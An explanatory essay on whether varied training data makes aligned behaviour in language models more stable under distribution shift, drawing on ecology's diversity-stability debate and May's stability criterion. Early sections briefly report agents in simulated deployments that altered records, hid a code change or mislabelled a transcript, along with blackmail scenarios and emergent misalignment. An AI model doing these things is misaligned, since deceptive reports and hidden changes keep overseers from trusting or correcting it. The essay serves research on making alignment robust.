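# Does diversity in training data make aligned behaviour more stable under distribution shift?

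## The question, and the background in model training and ecology

Companies that build large language models want them to write fluently, but also to answer honestly, refuse harmful requests and let people correct them. Behaviour that a model's developers intend in this way is called aligned behaviour, and developers teach it mostly by example. Examples cost money because a person or another model has to write and check each one. Suppose a developer can afford ten thousand. They could all be of one kind, such as conversations in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines. Or there could be a thousand each of ten kinds, including stories, moral advice and work with software tools. The broader set teaches more lessons, but each less thoroughly, and it is not obvious in advance which set produces a model that behaves better in a situation neither contains.

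A model will meet situations that its training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe safety training at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They admit that they cannot list every scenario in which Claude might do harm and train on it. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in training and those a model meets later. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is of a kind that the training data did not contain.

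Ecologists have a similar question. For about seventy years, they have argued over whether communities with many species are more stable than communities with few when the weather changes or a new species arrives. They have identified conditions under which diversity stabilises a system and others under which it destabilises one, and we can ask which of those conditions hold for training data.

### How a language model is trained

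Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. It gets most of its knowledge from this stage, along with its first expectations about how an AI behaves, many of which probably come from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on those expectations in situations that its safety training didn't cover well enough.

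After general pretraining, some developers add midtraining, which is further training on documents before the model is trained as an assistant. Anthropic has proposed using this stage for a varied set of synthetic documents about the rules a model should follow and the reasons behind them, because demonstrations alone are consistent with too many rules. For example, an assistant's refusal to explain how to pick a lock fits both "do not help burglars" and "do not discuss locks".

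In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects finished conversations and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The prompt, the available tools and the scoring rule together make up an environment, so variety in reinforcement learning means using a range of environments. Kutasov and colleagues teach aligned behaviour through documents, conversations and reinforcement learning.

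Fine-tuning sets can be far smaller than pretraining collections. Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, put some modern pretraining collections at over ten trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. One of the fine-tuning sets in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments held about 30 million, roughly 300,000 times fewer. Choosing what goes into so small a set matters much more than it would if there were room for everything.

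At every stage the data come from several data sources, meaning distinguishable parts such as a subject domain, a type of task or a conversation format. The sources that a model trains on together form a mixture, and each source's share is its mixture weight. The Pile, a public collection that *BiMix* (2024), a study of pretraining mixtures, took as one of its test cases, has 22 subsets and 825 GiB of text. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_i(\theta)$ for its average error on source $i$, and $w_i$ for that source's mixture weight, then training tries to make the following sum small:

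$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,L_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

(For reinforcement learning, $L_i$ is the negative of the average score.) In the second equation, the shares add up to one, so the developer can add a new source only by reducing the share of at least one other.

### Four kinds of shift

"New situations" covers at least four different things, and success with one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

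The mildest distribution shift is a change of topic. For example, a model trained to refuse requests about weapons may get a request about forging medical records in the same sort of conversation.

The format can also change, for example when a model whose safety training was almost entirely in chat, as Claude 4's was, starts to operate software tools by itself. Nothing suggests that such surprises will stop. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the fictional blackmail scenarios that first exposed the problem, but a later, wider search through simulated deployments still found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

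Hostile prompts are a different kind of shift because someone chooses them to make the model fail. Good average behaviour gives little protection against them, since an attacker who can try many prompts needs to find only one weakness. A training set that improves average behaviour may leave that weakness in place.

Later training changes the model rather than its inputs. A customer may fine-tune a finished model on its own documents, or the developer may train it further for programming, and either changes the weights that produced the aligned behaviour. One known result is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behaviour. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on code with hidden security flaws may begin to give harmful advice on matters unrelated to code.

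### The ecologists' debate

The idea that diversity stabilizes became famous mostly through the British ecologist Charles Elton's 1958 book on biological invasions. Elton argued that simple communities of plants and animals are more easily upset than rich ones, with more violent population swings and more damage from invaders. *Foreword to Chapter Eight* (Simberloff and Ricciardi, 2020) lists six reasons he gave. First, mathematical models with one predator and one prey fluctuate even without an outside shock. Second, in laboratory cultures of such pairs, one or both species tend to die out. Third, invaders had devastated islands far more than continents. Fourth, invasions and pest outbreaks were most frequent on farmland. Fifth, tropical forests seemed to have few outbreaks. Sixth, spraying against certain pests in Canadian orchards had set off plagues of others by killing their natural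 enemies.

Elton later gave up his point about tropical forests as more data came in. Some of his other points rest on comparisons between places that differ in much besides the number of species. Farmers, for instance, often grow imported plants whose natural enemies stayed behind, and they kill other species on purpose. Levine and D'Antonio (1999) add in *Elton Revisited* that he did not separate how easily a new species can establish itself from how much harm it does afterwards. Anyone who compares a diverse training set with a narrow one can make both mistakes. For example, the diverse set is often also better written.

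Three years before Elton's book, MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, had offered a mechanism. Picture a food web, a diagram of who eats whom, and let one species become abnormally common. If it has many predators, they share the surplus, and if it eats many kinds of prey, none of them suffers too much. If the species becomes rare instead, its predators can turn to other food. MacArthur therefore measured stability by the number of routes energy can take from the bottom of the web to the top, and by how evenly it spreads over them:

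$$S=-\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of the energy that takes route $i$. A single chain scores zero, and four equally used routes score $\log 4$. A community can reach a given score with many species on narrow diets or with fewer species on wide ones. MacArthur also saw a price in this, because a narrow diet is the efficient one, and he supposed that natural selection favours as much efficiency as a necessary minimum of stability allows. The developer with ten thousand examples to spend is in a rather similar position.

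MacArthur required in advance that his stability function increase with the number of links in the web, and then picked one that does. So $S$ *defines* stability as a kind of diversity, and the formula doesn't show that diversity produces stability. That claim rests on his verbal argument about shared surpluses and alternative foods, which is plausible but is not a theorem about how populations change.

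In 1972, however, Robert May showed mathematically that adding species tends to make model communities less stable when they are assembled at random, with interactions of random strength. McCann (2000), in a review of the debate, calls the result puzzling because real ecosystems are plainly both complex and diverse. The result was still influential. The 2010 review *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* describes an almost complete reversal of opinion, from "diversity brings stability" to "diversity brings instability", and attributes part of the problem to the word "stability", which covers many different properties.

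Later work mostly asked under what conditions each side is right. McCann recounts that Peter Yodzis built models from recorded feeding relationships, with plausible interaction strengths, and that these were generally more stable than random ones. In 1982 David Tilman began a long study of more than 200 grassland plots in Minnesota. Total plant mass varied less from year to year in plots with more species, while the variability of single species hardly depended on diversity. This distinction between a whole community and its parts has held up. Pan, Hautier and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities*, treat it as widely accepted that diversity stabilises the community. Across 8,243 plots on five continents, they found that single populations were less stable on average where there were more species, when the average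 gave more weight to abundant species. The plots were natural or semi-natural and none came from a diversity experiment, so this result is an association. The theoretical dispute also continues. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, reuses May's title and reworks his argument without random matrices, disputing the broad conclusion that others drew from it.

### From species to data sources

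To use any of this for language models one has to say what corresponds to what.

| In ecology | In model training |
|---|---|
| Species | Data source, such as chat transcripts, stories or tool-use tasks |
| Abundance of a species | Mixture weight of a source |
| Environmental change, such as a drought | Distribution shift, such as a new topic or format |
| Ecosystem function, such as total plant growth | Aligned behaviour, such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests |

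The third row fits some shifts better than others. A new topic or format is like a dry summer, because conditions change and the system has to cope as it is. Later training is more like the arrival of a foreign species, which was Elton's subject, because it adds something new to the system and may displace what was there. Hostile prompts have no good counterpart in the table, because the people who write them search for the model's weaknesses, and nothing in a drought does that.

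The main weakness of the analogy lies in the first row. Species reproduce, and they act on one another. A grass takes water from the clover beside it, and after a good year there is more grass. A training example does neither of these things. One step of training changes the model's weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\nabla L_i(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\nabla L_i$ gives the direction in which the error on source $i$ rises fastest. Two sources affect each other only through $\theta$. Training on stories moves the weights, and the new weights may be better or worse for tool use. The shares $w_i$, meanwhile, stay where the developer or the developer's algorithm puts them, and no source spreads because conditions have come to suit it.

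Once training ends, the sources play no further role, and the model handles new situations with a single set of weights. Ecological results that depend on populations growing back after a disturbance therefore do not readily translate to models. Results about the average of several parts that do not all fail together are more likely to apply, provided the model contains such parts. Only experiments can show whether the lessons of ten sources stay partly separate in the weights or blend into one.

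### Ecology in earlier machine-learning research

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed from ecology before. A brief search of preprints found no one who had applied the diversity–stability results to the training mixture of a single model, or to aligned behaviour, so the table above appears to be a new proposal. The closest published uses concern groups of models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, start from response diversity, the ecologists' term for differences in how parts that do the same job react to a disturbance. They compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, after correcting for length and for which characters occur. Pairs that differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often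 on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (mean −0.216, 95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) but negative on all ten. Once they held the compression measure fixed, differences in the answers' *meaning* did not predict fewer shared errors. If something similar is true of training data, sources that merely look different to a human reader may offer little protection.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, also used a fixed budget, dividing the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. They then retrained the models for ten rounds on their own pooled output, which usually degrades a model. The single model, trained on all the text, did best at first, but four models did best on average over the ten rounds. The sixteen began badly but improved. Each model in the larger groups saw less text, so the benefit came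 from variety between models, and the result does not show that one model gains from varied data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), a related study of models that train partly on one another's output, found that a larger synthetic share generally made the models more alike, even when each had different real data.

Other researchers have used ecology's measures of diversity but not its theory of stability. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) applies ecologists' distinction between variety within groups and variety across groups to model answers. Estève and colleagues selected French pretraining text for high entropy, the same formula as MacArthur's $S$ but computed over words, and could discard up to 94% of the collection without loss of performance. Random selection allowed equally large cuts, so diversity doesn't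 explain those, though it may have contributed to a gain of up to ten points on certain tasks. All of these tests measured language skill, not safety.

The insurance idea is that a varied community produces more and fluctuates less as conditions change. It appears in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026), which spans biology, economics and computing. In the paper's simulation, the task drifted over time, and producers with different specialities had 70% higher average output than producers with similar specialities, with half the relative variability. The simulation used no ecological data, and its producers stay separate, whereas data sources inside one model do not.

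*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) does not involve ecology, but its experiment is closer to the developer's choice. Researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using mixtures in which some sentences favoured a rule based on word order and others a rule based on grammatical structure. They repeated each mixture with 50 random starting points. The models settled into memorizing their examples when the data had little diversity, and settled on a general rule when it had a lot. At intermediate levels of diversity, training was unstable. This suggests that widening a narrow dataset only a little could make a developer's model less predictable.

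## What counts as diversity and what counts as stability

How much a developer has diversified a training set depends on the measure of diversity, and reasonable measures can rank the same two sets differently. Stability is even harder to define, because which of two models is more stable can depend on the distribution shift used to test them. Whether diversity makes aligned behaviour more stable therefore has no single answer until both terms are defined.

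### Counting the sources

The simplest measure is richness, the number of species in a community or of data sources in a mixture. It takes no account of shares. Evenness does, and is highest when every source has the same share. Ecologists combine the two in an effective number, which is how many equally common species would be as diverse as the community in question. One common version, with $w_i$ for the shares as before, is

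$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two randomly chosen examples come from the same source. With ten equal sources, the sum is $10\times 0.1^2=0.1$, so $N=10$. If one source has 91% of the examples and the other nine have 1% each, the sum is $0.91^2+9\times 0.01^2=0.829$, and $N$ is about 1.2. A developer who adds nine sources of this size to a single-source chat dataset multiplies its richness by ten but its effective number of sources by only about 1.2.

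Squaring the shares is a choice, though. In the family of measures that ecologists call Hill numbers, the order $q$ determines how little the rare sources count:

$$N_q=\Big(\sum_i w_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

For the lopsided mixture, order 0 gives 10, order 1 (taken as a limit) gives 1.65, order 2 gives 1.2, and the limit of very high orders gives 1.1. MacArthur's $S$ is the logarithm of the order-1 number. The mathematics doesn't determine which order is right for training data. In a set of ten thousand conversations, a source that makes up 1% still has a hundred examples. If a hundred are enough to teach a simple lesson, plain richness describes the set better than the effective number.

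Neither richness nor evenness depends on how different the sources are. Ecologists use "functional diversity" for the range of things that species do, such as fixing nitrogen or rooting deeply. Ten chat datasets that one model wrote from one template would score perfectly on evenness and have almost no functional diversity. Response diversity, which Tieman and Markou started from, is harder to measure and probably matters more here. For a mixture, it would mean that what a model learns from different sources fails in different situations. A developer can check this only by training on the sources and testing the results.

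### Measuring variety in text

Many datasets have no labelled sources to count. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, found no generally accepted measure of diversity for instruction data. One method it describes used ChatGPT to tag each instruction and then calculated the share of all tags that appeared in a dataset, which is also a measure of richness.

Most other measures start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The most popular one is the average distance between pairs of texts. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that it flattens as diversity grows. With equal and wholly dissimilar groups of texts, going from ten groups to twenty moves it only from 0.90 to 0.95. They proposed an effective number instead. Put the similarity of every pair of $n$ texts into a table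 $K$, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The eigenvalues add up to one and take the place of the shares:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi Score is the order-1 Hill number, modified to account for similarity between items. Doubling the number of dissimilar groups doubles the score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to the other orders.

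The lopsided mixture has a Vendi score of 1.65 if its sources are wholly dissimilar and each repeats one text. Ten equal sources that each repeat one text also score 1.65 if any two of them are 90% similar, because the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.91 and nine copies of 0.01. A developer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether to rebalance the data, as the first mixture requires, or add new material, as the second does.

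The score also depends on the similarity function, which the user has to choose. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found, for example, that embeddings of writing style could not capture diversity of meaning. They tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying only the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or the distance between them. Every measure that responded strongly to one of these also responded to at least one of the others, so users can't tell from a higher score which of the three has increased. On Wikipedia sentences, the best measure, which links texts into a network, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance at all.

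Ideally, a similarity function for safety data would track what a model learns from each example. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It represents each pair of preferred and rejected answers by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two, then selects pairs whose differences are large and point in different directions. Training on 30,000 of 259,000 pairs, or 11.6%, recovered most of the safety gain from training on all of them.

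### An early test of coverage

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, measured diversity as coverage. If $V$ is the full pool of instructions and $A$ the subset chosen for training, then

$$d(A)=\sum_{v\in V}\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{sim}(a,v).$$

Each instruction in the pool adds to $d(A)$ its similarity to the nearest chosen instruction, so $d(A)$ is lower when the subset includes nothing from a region of the pool. A subset can cover the pool perfectly and still be narrow if the pool itself is narrow.

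The researchers built each training set one example at a time, always adding the example with the highest weighted sum of quality and added coverage. They compared these sets with sets of the same size chosen by quality alone. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B, a small model from early 2023, on selections from five instruction datasets, and rated its answers with a scoring model trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Including coverage raised the average score by 1.5% and the score on the worst tenth of test instructions by 5.2%. The worst-tenth gain ranged from about 3% on UltraChat to 9% on Alpaca, though on Alpaca the score on the best tenth fell slightly. In a second test, with Claude 2 as judge, the worst tenth improved on four of the five datasets. Putting too much weight on coverage hurt performance significantly.

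The 1.5% alone would have looked small. The varied selections more often contained the training instruction closest to a given test instruction, which Bukharin and colleagues offer as one possible explanation for the larger gain. If they are right, the varied sets helped partly by making the test more familiar, and the result is weaker evidence about situations that no training example resembles.

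### Kinds of stability

Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, reviewed 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and judged the general term "stability" "so ambiguous as to be useless". They wanted ecologists to name a specific property instead: constancy (staying essentially unchanged), resilience (returning to the earlier state after a temporary disturbance) or persistence (lasting through time). They also listed six things to specify: the variable, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, the spatial scale and the temporal scale. A result such as "refusals of harmful requests fell by five points after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on medical text" specifies most of these, unlike "varied data made the model more stable", which specifies none.

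Ives and Carpenter (2007), in *Stability and Diversity of Ecosystems*, classify stability partly by what disturbs the system. After a brief shock, one can measure how fast the system returns to its equilibrium. Under repeated shocks, one can measure resistance, meaning how little each shock moves the system. Return and resistance together determine how much the system varies over time. Under a lasting change, such as the acidification of a lake, one can measure how far the equilibrium moves, or how much change the system can take before a species dies out. Ives and Carpenter computed 13 such measures for a simple model of competing species, averaging over thousands of random communities. Stability rose with diversity on four measures, fell on six and hardly changed on three.

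Diversity can increase stability by one measure and reduce it by another, even under the same disturbance. In one ecological model, communities with more species were more likely to repel an invading species, but an invader that did get in caused more extinctions.

Most of these properties have a rough counterpart that one can measure in a language model.

| Kind of stability | In an ecosystem | In a model |
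|---|---|---|
| Return after disturbance | How fast plant growth recovers after a fire | Whether good behaviour resumes once a hostile user stops |
| Resistance | How little growth changes in a warmer climate | OOD score, compared with the score in familiar situations |
| Variability | Ups and downs of total growth over the years | Spread of scores across topics, formats and repeated runs |
| Persistence | Whether the community lasts | Loss of score under hostile prompts, and loss after further training |

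The first row is the weakest, because a model fine-tuned into bad behaviour stays that way until someone trains it again. The third row compares behaviour across settings, whereas Tilman's result in the Minnesota grassland compared years. The last row is a matter of degree. It follows *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026), which distinguishes whether aligned behaviour generalizes from whether it persists.

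An OOD score also depends on how far the test is from the training data. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, an effect that appeared in tests close to the training data faded in tests further away.

A model can behave badly and still score as very stable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the share of its original success rate that an AI agent keeps when conditions change. If we apply this to good behaviour, a model that falls from 90% to 63% scores 70%, and one that falls from 40% to 36% scores 90%, even though the first still behaves well much more often. The paper measures consistency over repeated runs of a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, since they want to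 measure reliability separately from ability, but it means that any figure for stability should be reported with the level of good behaviour.

### When diversity raises one kind and lowers another

Ives and Carpenter also surveyed 52 studies, most of them experiments. Of the 59 relationships that used the four most common kinds of stability, 41 were positive and 8 negative. They attribute the positive majority to the choice of definitions, since researchers had mostly studied kinds of stability for which theory already predicts a positive relationship. Alignment researchers could produce a similar majority by testing mainly changes of topic.

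Pennekamp, Pontarp and colleagues (2018), in *Biodiversity increases and decreases ecosystem stability*, measured two kinds of stability in the same bottles. They grew one to six species of ciliates, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, in 53 combinations at six constant temperatures from 15 to 25 °C. They sampled 690 bottles 19 times over 40 days. Temporal stability was the average total mass of ciliates over time divided by its standard deviation. Resistance was the change in total mass per degree of warming, compared with bottles at 15 °C.

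Bottles with more species were steadier over time at every temperature (an effect of 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, standard error 0.065), but they resisted warming less well. For each unit of log richness, they lost an additional 0.006 milligrams of mass per millilitre for every degree of warming (standard error 0.0018). Bottles with more species started with more mass to lose, but their resistance was also lower relative to their mass.

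The likely reason is low response diversity. Most of the species either lost mass in the warmth or did not react to it, so adding species to a bottle gave little extra protection against warming, although it did smooth out ordinary fluctuations. In a plain-language account for TheScienceBreaker, the researchers stress that the number of species does not measure how differently they respond to change. Similarly, training on ten data sources that are all chat transcripts might even out a model's behaviour across topics without making it more stable when the model starts to operate software tools.

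Among bottles with the same number of species, however, the two kinds of stability rose together, so some combinations of species were more stable in both senses. A developer might likewise gain more from choosing data sources well than from adding more of them.

Pennekamp and colleagues then put the two measures on a common scale and added them up. The sum did not change with the number of species, so it hid the effect diversity had on each measure. When they replaced the plain sum with one in which each measure counts mainly once it passes a threshold, overall stability was highest at intermediate diversity for some thresholds and lowest there for others.

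A single average alignment score can hide differences between how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations and how it behaves after further training. Suppose a model trained on narrow data behaves well in 60% of unfamiliar situations and, after further training, in 80% of familiar ones. For a model trained on varied data, the figures are 80% and 60%. Both models average 70%, but a company that keeps its model's weights private should prefer the one trained on varied data, while a company that lets customers fine-tune its model may well prefer the one trained on narrow data.

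Using an average matters more because models that do well on one test mostly don't do well on the others. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found a mean rank correlation of 0.107 between alignment evaluations. This is higher than chance would produce, which they take as a sign of some shared underlying tendency, but it is far too weak for one test to substitute for another.

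Researchers still average scores, often for good practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues average resistance to attack over four benchmarks, then average that result with a score for general usefulness, so a model's overall score can improve even if the model becomes easier to break in one way. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would look fine on average. They are concerned with accidents in ordinary work, and hostile prompts make the problem worse.

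## May's argument that complexity makes a system unstable

Robert May's 1972 result applies to one narrow kind of stability, a community's return to equilibrium after a very small disturbance. It does not cover droughts, invasions or anything else that pushes a system far from equilibrium. The result is precise within that limit, and it rests on few enough assumptions that we can compare each one with language-model training.

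### The derivation

Take $n$ species, where the growth of each may depend on all the others in some complicated way. At an equilibrium no population changes. Now push every population slightly away from it, and write $y_i$ for the displacement of species $i$. As long as the displacements are small, they follow a linear equation,

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=A\,y,$$

in which the entry $A_{ij}$ of the matrix $A$ is the effect of species $j$ on the growth of species $i$ near the equilibrium.

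Nobody could measure all these effects in a large community, so May drew them at random. He gave each species a self-damping of 1 ($A_{ii}=-1$), so that on its own it would return to equilibrium. He let each species affect any other species with probability $C$, the connectance, and set the remaining effects to zero. The nonzero effects are equally likely to help or harm, with mean zero and typical size (standard deviation) $a$, the interaction strength.

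The solutions of the equation are made of terms like $e^{\lambda t}$, where the numbers $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. Every disturbance dies out only if all the eigenvalues have a negative real part. For large $n$, the random effects alone would give eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc around zero, with radius $a\sqrt{nC}$. Self-damping moves the whole disc one unit to the left, so it lies entirely on the negative side when

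$$a\sqrt{nC}<1.$$

A large community is almost surely stable below this limit and almost surely unstable above it.

The square root arises because the effects of different species partly cancel. Each species responds to the displacements of about $nC$ others from equilibrium, and because these effects have random signs, their sum grows only as the square root of their number. The community becomes unstable when this combined effect exceeds each species' own damping.

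With $a=0.5$ and $C=0.2$, for example, the limit is $1/(a^2C)=20$ species. At 40 species, $a\sqrt{nC}$ is $0.5\times\sqrt{8}=1.41$, and the community is almost certainly unstable. If the interactions weaken to $a=0.3$, the value falls to 0.85 and the same 40 species are stable. The formula is exact only for very large $n$, but when May compared it with earlier computer experiments on four to ten variables, it was off by no more than 30%.

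A community can stay stable as it gains species if its interactions become weaker or sparser. May concluded that species that interact with many others should do so weakly, and that communities would be more stable if species interacted mostly within small groups.

### What the result is a paradox about

Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues (2024) set out May's argument in *Complex systems in ecology*. Ecosystems with many species are observed to last for a long time. May assumed that such an ecosystem is at equilibrium and that its interactions are complicated enough to treat as random. Under these assumptions, the ecosystem should be unstable.

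May's result could be reconciled with the existence of complex communities in several ways, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right. Real communities may contain fewer strong interactions than they seem to, or they may never settle at an equilibrium. The result may also matter less than it seems, because a community without a stable equilibrium can keep fluctuating without losing any species. May probably blamed the assumption of randomness, since he wrote of the "devious strategies" that nature must use. Akjouj and colleagues note that ecological data never clearly supported his prediction.

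### Interactions that are not random

In May's matrices the effect of foxes on rabbits is unrelated to the effect of rabbits on foxes. In nature the two have opposite signs. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept the sizes of the individual effects and changed only how they were paired. Let $\tau$ be the correlation between the two effects in a pair. The disc of eigenvalues then becomes an ellipse, and the condition for stability becomes

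$$a\sqrt{nC}\,(1+\tau)<1.$$

| Pairs of interactions | $\tau$ | Limit on $a\sqrt{nC}$ | Limit on $n$ if $a=0.5$, $C=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Predator and prey | −0.64 | 2.75 | about 151 |
| Random mix of mutualists and competitors | 0.64 | 0.61 | about 7 |

In all three rows, the effects average zero and have the same typical size. Predator–prey pairs are stabilizing because if rabbits become too common, foxes multiply and bring their numbers back down. Competition is destabilizing because when one species gains, the other declines, which helps the first gain even more.

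When Allesina and Tang made predator–prey webs more realistic by arranging the pairs according to two standard models of who eats whom, the webs became less stable under both models. With one set of parameters, unstructured predator–prey webs had at least an even chance of stability up to 745 species, compared with 295 for webs built on the niche model and 109 for random webs.

Another reply to May concerns weak links, which are far more common in real food webs than strong ones. Kevin McCann, Alan Hastings and Gary Huxel argued in 1998 that weak links damp the swings between strongly linked predators and their prey. In their models, adding species could steady a food web, provided that most of the links were weak. Allesina and Tang found that having mostly weak links made predator–prey webs less stable. But they held the typical strength $a$ constant, whereas adding weakly linked species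 to a real web lowers it. They also studied recovery from a tiny disturbance, while McCann and his colleagues studied how far populations swing. I see no real contradiction between the two results.

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's argument on 116 food webs of 6 to 54 species from the sea, fresh water and land. For each web, they calculated a matrix like May's from diets, biomass and consumption rates, and measured how much self-damping the web would need to be stable. Neither the number of species (P = 0.97) nor connectance (P = 0.98) explained any of the variation in the self-damping needed. May's combined measure $a\sqrt{nC}$ explained 4% of it (P = 0.02), so the title slightly overstates the result, but the slope was only 0.005. In fully randomized versions of the same webs, the slope was 0.33 and the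 measure explained 66%.

The researchers then removed one feature of the webs at a time. When they replaced the many weak and few strong links with links of normally distributed strength, much of May's effect returned (slope 0.24, 65% of the variation). Breaking the correlation within pairs restored less of it (slope 0.06, 20%). Webs with more species and links also had weaker interactions (rank correlation −0.64), much as May had suggested.

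Part of this comes from the method, because Jacquet and colleagues calculated each prey's effect on its predator from the predator's effect on the prey, which made the two related. They also had no data on self-damping, and if it is stronger in complex webs, that alone could hide a relationship between complexity and stability. They suspect that weak links mattered so much because their webs were small, since the exact distribution of link strengths should stop mattering in webs of several hundred species.

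Self-damping can change as a community gains species. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, modelled competitors whose own growth rises with their density $x$ as $x^{\alpha}$, while the harm they suffer from others rises as $x^{\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, adding species destabilizes the community, as in May's model. If $\beta$ is larger, each population shrinks as species join, and damping relative to the interactions grows in proportion to $n$. The random push from interactions grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so a larger community is more stable. May's conclusion depends on holding damping and interaction strength fixed while $n$ rises, which matters when applying it to another field.

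### The premises in ordinary training

Each new species in May's model adds a variable, but a new data source does not, because the variables in training are the trained model's weights and their number stays the same. The number of data sources therefore does not correspond directly to the $n$ in May's criterion.

The equilibrium in May's argument corresponds to a point where training on the mixture no longer moves the weights on average. Developers often stop before reaching such a point, particularly in fine-tuning, but we can still ask whether it would be stable. Self-damping also has a plausible counterpart, because training on each source alone would pull the weights back towards values that suit that source. Of these three premises, only that of random, unrelated interactions fails outright.

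To see why, suppose that the mixture weights $w_i$ are fixed and the training steps are extremely small. The model's weights $\theta$ then move steadily downhill on the combined loss $L=\sum_i w_iL_i$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

Near a minimum, a small displacement $y$ of the weights follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=-H\,y,\qquad H_{jk}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k}.$$

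The matrix $-H$ takes the place of May's $A$, where $H$ is the curvature matrix of the loss. $H$ is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference, so its eigenvalues are real. At a minimum the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction, so $H$ has no negative eigenvalues and $-H$ has no positive ones. In this linear analysis, no small disturbance grows, though some may persist because a large model usually has directions in which the loss is flat.

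This argument does not depend on the number of sources. Adding a source changes $L$ and moves the minimum, but the new minimum is stable for the same reason as the old one, so May's instability cannot arise there.

Symmetry alone would not make the system stable, because a random symmetric matrix has $\tau=1$, which lowers the limit on $a\sqrt{nC}$ to one half. Training avoids this instability because it moves downhill on the loss. If it comes near an equilibrium that is not a minimum, a small disturbance pushes it towards a lower loss.

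Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2020), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, study a nonlinear version of May's model in which the random forces have a downhill part and a part that circulates. With strong damping there is typically one equilibrium, and it is stable. When damping falls below a threshold, there are suddenly very many equilibria, and just below the threshold typically all of them are unstable unless the forces are purely downhill. *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition* (2015) had already described the purely downhill case, where stable equilibria are a small fraction of the total but still very numerous. In that case, with 100 variables and damping at half the threshold, the leading terms of the 2020 formulas give about $10^{14}$ equilibria, of which roughly a thousand are stable. If training is at all like this,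 a complicated data mixture might affect *which* minimum a model reaches, and two runs might reach different ones, without either minimum being unstable.

### Steps of finite size

Real training takes steps of some size $\eta$. Each step multiplies a displacement along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the displacement stays bounded only if $\eta\lambda\le 2$. A new source could break this condition by making the loss curve more sharply. But at any given setting of the weights, the mixture's curvature is a weighted average of the sources' curvatures, so it cannot exceed that of the sharpest source, however many sources there are.

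Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with up to 787 million weights. The step size was often close to the largest that the linear analysis allows. The loss also curved slightly downwards in some directions throughout training, so these models were not at a minimum. According to the linear analysis, the weights should have diverged along those directions at any step size, yet training remained stable. The derivation above is therefore a good reason not to apply May's criterion to training, but it does not describe well how large models stay stable.

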